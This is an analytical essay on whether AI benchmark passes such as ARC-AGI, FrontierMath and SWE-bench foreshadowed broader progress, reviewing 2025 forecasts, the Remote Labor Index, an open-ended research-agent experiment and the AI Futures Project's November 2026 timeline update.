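Outsiders can rarely run the experiments that would isolate the effect of developers' preparation for a challenge, but they can watch what happens after a system passes. If the pass reflects general progress, other abilities should improve over the next year or so, including some that developers could not easily train for. Several people also recorded in advance what they expected from these challenges.

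### The forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares these forecasts with the results. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they did not represent expert opinion as a whole.

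| Question | When the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
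| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey that asked for FrontierMath forecasts was open. According to Epoch AI's figures, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 11 percent before the announcement and 51 percent after it. The earlier forecast was already too low by the end of 2024, and the later one was too high because forecasters overreacted to o3. The combined median was almost exactly right, partly because of how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement.

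Epoch AI's reviewer had also overreacted. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50 percent comfortably and considered 75 percent a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The faults that Epoch AI's audit later found in FrontierMath may help explain why he was wrong. They also suggest that luck played a larger part in the survey's accuracy, since the best models would probably have scored well above 40 percent on a corrected test.

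The prediction market Manifold hosted the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, with "30% - 100%" as the highest answer. Traders eventually gave that answer an 89 percent probability, which made the market nearly useless for distinguishing a modest gain from an enormous one. Manifold opened a replacement with narrower ranges, explaining that AI had "already exceeded expectations".

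Some respondents raised their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because companies were optimising for it, and some lowered their forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to advertise hacking skills. The median forecast was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Faulty questions in SWE-bench Verified may explain the first error. By OpenAI's later estimate, even a perfect model could honestly score only about 84 percent, so the forecast of 88 percent was probably out of reach. Results from two tests are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that these forecasters underestimated the effect of targeting.

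Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but the forecast would have been too low even with the correct one. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even the tripling that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. Their 80 percent confidence ranges contained the result 77 percent of the time for FrontierMath but only 58 percent for revenue.

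Spending on the new models grew faster than a group unusually optimistic about AI had predicted. This suggests that the gains on tests were real, since customers should have found the models disappointing if most of the gains had come from preparing for the tests. The evidence is only indirect, because revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how many people have heard of a product.

Accurate forecasts of test scores did not resolve the disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expects it soon, with Ege Erdil of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about what high scores mean, so both could have predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath without changing their views.

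### Chollet before and after o3

OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles, so its score did not meet the condition that Chollet had given Patel in June 2024 for a milestone on the way to AGI. Chollet still considered the result a real change in what AI could do. In 2025 he told Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. He had previously thought that language models could not adapt to a new task, but because of o3, he now thought they were gaining that ability.

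Chollet also changed his criterion for recognizing AGI. In December 2024 he wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize was still using this criterion a year later.

The two changes are compatible, since a new model can both bring AGI closer and reveal that a test demanded less than its designer thought. The new criterion is also hard to target, because developers cannot train for puzzles that nobody has invented. But it is poorly suited to forecasting, because no single score satisfies it and the answer depends on how inventive the puzzle designers are and how long they keep trying. A forecast that can be proved right or wrong by a certain date needs a fixed target, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target".

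Chollet's more specific predictions were easier to check. When ARC Prize published o3's results, he wrote that o3 might score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computation. He was right but still overestimated the models, since no system on the public leaderboards scored above 5 percent in early 2025.

In July 2026, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put saturation of ARC-AGI-3 at the end of the year. The best score was then 7.8 percent. He thought reaching 50 percent would depend more on better support for memory and planning than on greater intelligence. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the test with OpenAI's memory settings and scored 62.7 percent without them. The extrapolation was therefore about right with those settings, and his remark about memory helps explain why it failed without them.

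### Whether ARC-AGI gave early warning

ARC Prize claims in *ARC-AGI-3* that its first test, ARC-AGI-1, was in late 2024 "the only benchmark to precisely identify the advent of frontier AI fluid reasoning", meaning the ability to work out unfamiliar problems. It also claims that progress on its second, ARC-AGI-2, tracked the improvements in reasoning that made coding agents useful, and that the two tests together signalled these advances between late 2024 and late 2025.

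Scores on other tests rose at the same time or earlier. OpenAI announced o3's large gains on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified on the same day as its ARC scores. Three months before that, OpenAI had introduced o1, its first reasoning model, and reported that it solved 74 percent of a difficult school mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. When ARC Prize tested the preview version of o1, it did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model. The improvement from reasoning models was therefore visible on the mathematics exam about three months before it was visible on ARC.

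Years of growth in the size of language models had hardly raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, whereas larger models had steadily improved at mathematics. A sudden rise on ARC was therefore harder to explain as a continuation of earlier progress. It seems fair to call ARC-AGI-1 "one of the clearest" benchmarks, though ARC Prize was wrong to call it "the only benchmark".

The claim about coding agents is weaker. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay by a programmer with almost 40 years' experience, dates the turning point to November 2025 and credits it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 running in the company's Claude Code harness. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, below both Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2, so the model that most impressed programmers did not have the top score. The high scores also arrived with the models, which gave forecasters no time to act on them. ARC-AGI-2 scores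 did show the change more sharply than those on SWE-bench Verified, where the record rose by only 6 points in about six months.

The pass on ARC-AGI-1 came 11 months before the turning point and would have been useful advance notice, but ARC Prize linked its tests to coding agents only afterwards. Before o3, ARC Prize said on its home page that progress towards AGI had stalled. Drawing the connection in April 2026 was much easier than predicting in 2024 that a pass would lead to useful coding agents within a year.

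Two kinds of evidence would count against the tests as signals of reasoning, and both exist to some degree. The first is a high score from a system that cannot reason about anything else. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to a paper about a network with 7 million parameters that can only solve puzzles. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score. High scores are therefore a signal, at best, only for general-purpose models. The second is evidence that developers trained on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* states that ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, and that dense enough practice could remove the need to adapt to new puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that ARC-AGI-2 scores "precisely" corroborate better reasoning.

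Still, a forecaster who took o3's scores as a sign of broader progress would have forecast well. Within nine months, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved every problem at the 2025 world finals of a university programming contest. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. AI systems passed FrontierMath's hardest tier in mid-2026, only a few months before the solutions to famous open problems. They beat ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, too recently to judge what will follow.

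Most of these successes came in work that a computer can check. ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that AI could reliably automate a task only if the model already knew the field well and the task gave clear feedback on whether an answer was right.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass.

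These projects are harder to prepare for than grid puzzles. No program can confirm that an animation or a floor plan is good enough, so developers can't easily generate large numbers of practice projects with reliable grades. The challenge's projects also vary widely, and the organisers kept nearly all of them private.

At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the benchmark's tasks. o3 had beaten ARC-AGI-1's 85 percent target ten months earlier, so a forecaster who expected o3's result to bring immediate automation of office work would have been badly wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, so a forecast of large gains after a two-year delay would have been correct.

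GPT-6 Astra's results on the announced challenges were a poor guide to how much paid work it could do at the time. It solved all but one of the private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and nearly every hidden game in ARC-AGI-3, but scored only about 21 percent on the freelance projects.

The index has become a published target too. Anthropic included Fable 5.2's score in the model's launch announcement, next to lower scores for rival models and its own Opus 5.5. The 20-point lead is far too large to be chance on 240 projects. It could reflect better general ability, a particular strength in office work, or training on similar commissions. A large AI company can easily afford to hire freelancers to write and mark practice projects. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is better evidence of broad progress than a rise on ARC-AGI-2, but that evidence will weaken as more companies advertise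 their scores.

### A gap that may be widening

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones, and think most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research look only at the easily verified tasks.

Their main evidence is an experiment that all three helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

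The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When the researchers repeated one experiment with a different model and harness, nearly all the same failures appeared.

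The agents could not have seen the answers because the papers were unpublished. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and might have favoured their own approach to the question. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and, in the repeat, GPT-5.6 Sol, which stronger models had replaced by November. The experiment happened only once, so it can show a gap but not that the gap is growing.

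Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In the title of new results published on 20 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said that abilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

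Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from test scores with data from inside AI companies. He measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated length is 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed, and he finds the gap is growing. OpenAI's data still show rapid improvement, with its agents completing an estimated 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

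A widening gap is consistent with both readings. In autumn 2025 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 29 percent, roughly 27 points above the best on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects. By November 2026 the gap was about 55 points, although the best score on the index had risen sixteenfold. If scores on open-ended work follow the same S-shaped curve as the test scores but a year or two later, the gap will widen while the test scores climb and close after they level off. Kapoor and colleagues would then be right about the gap in 2026, and the tests would still have been an early sign of broad gains. If open-ended work depends on something that training on checkable tasks does not supply, the gap will stay open. The main tests are now near their ceilings, so scores on freelance projects and repeats of the research experiment should start to show which is happening.

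### The forecast update of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which had relied heavily on tests in its forecasts, was already looking for other evidence. Its detailed scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

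Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's forecasting model had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of programming task that an AI model can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they explained in August that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to fully automated programming, or whether any finite one would. They added two measures of AI in use, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. They extrapolated the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so a rise from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling.

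On 10 November the group moved its forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even the group's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 percent chance of this before 2029. In November the group also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

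No score on an announced challenge prompted this change. The biggest single influence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at the company interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4 percent.

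The estimate depends on tests, however. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Preparing models for many tests at once would raise such an index.

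When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration factor of only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' ability, or that they might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The choice of which models to include makes a large difference to the forecast. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With an acceleration of 1.4 instead, it contributes about 1.3.

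METR also used interviews and internal records, which a developer could not have prepared for as it does for a benchmark. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore examine the part of the case based on test scores much more easily than the rest.
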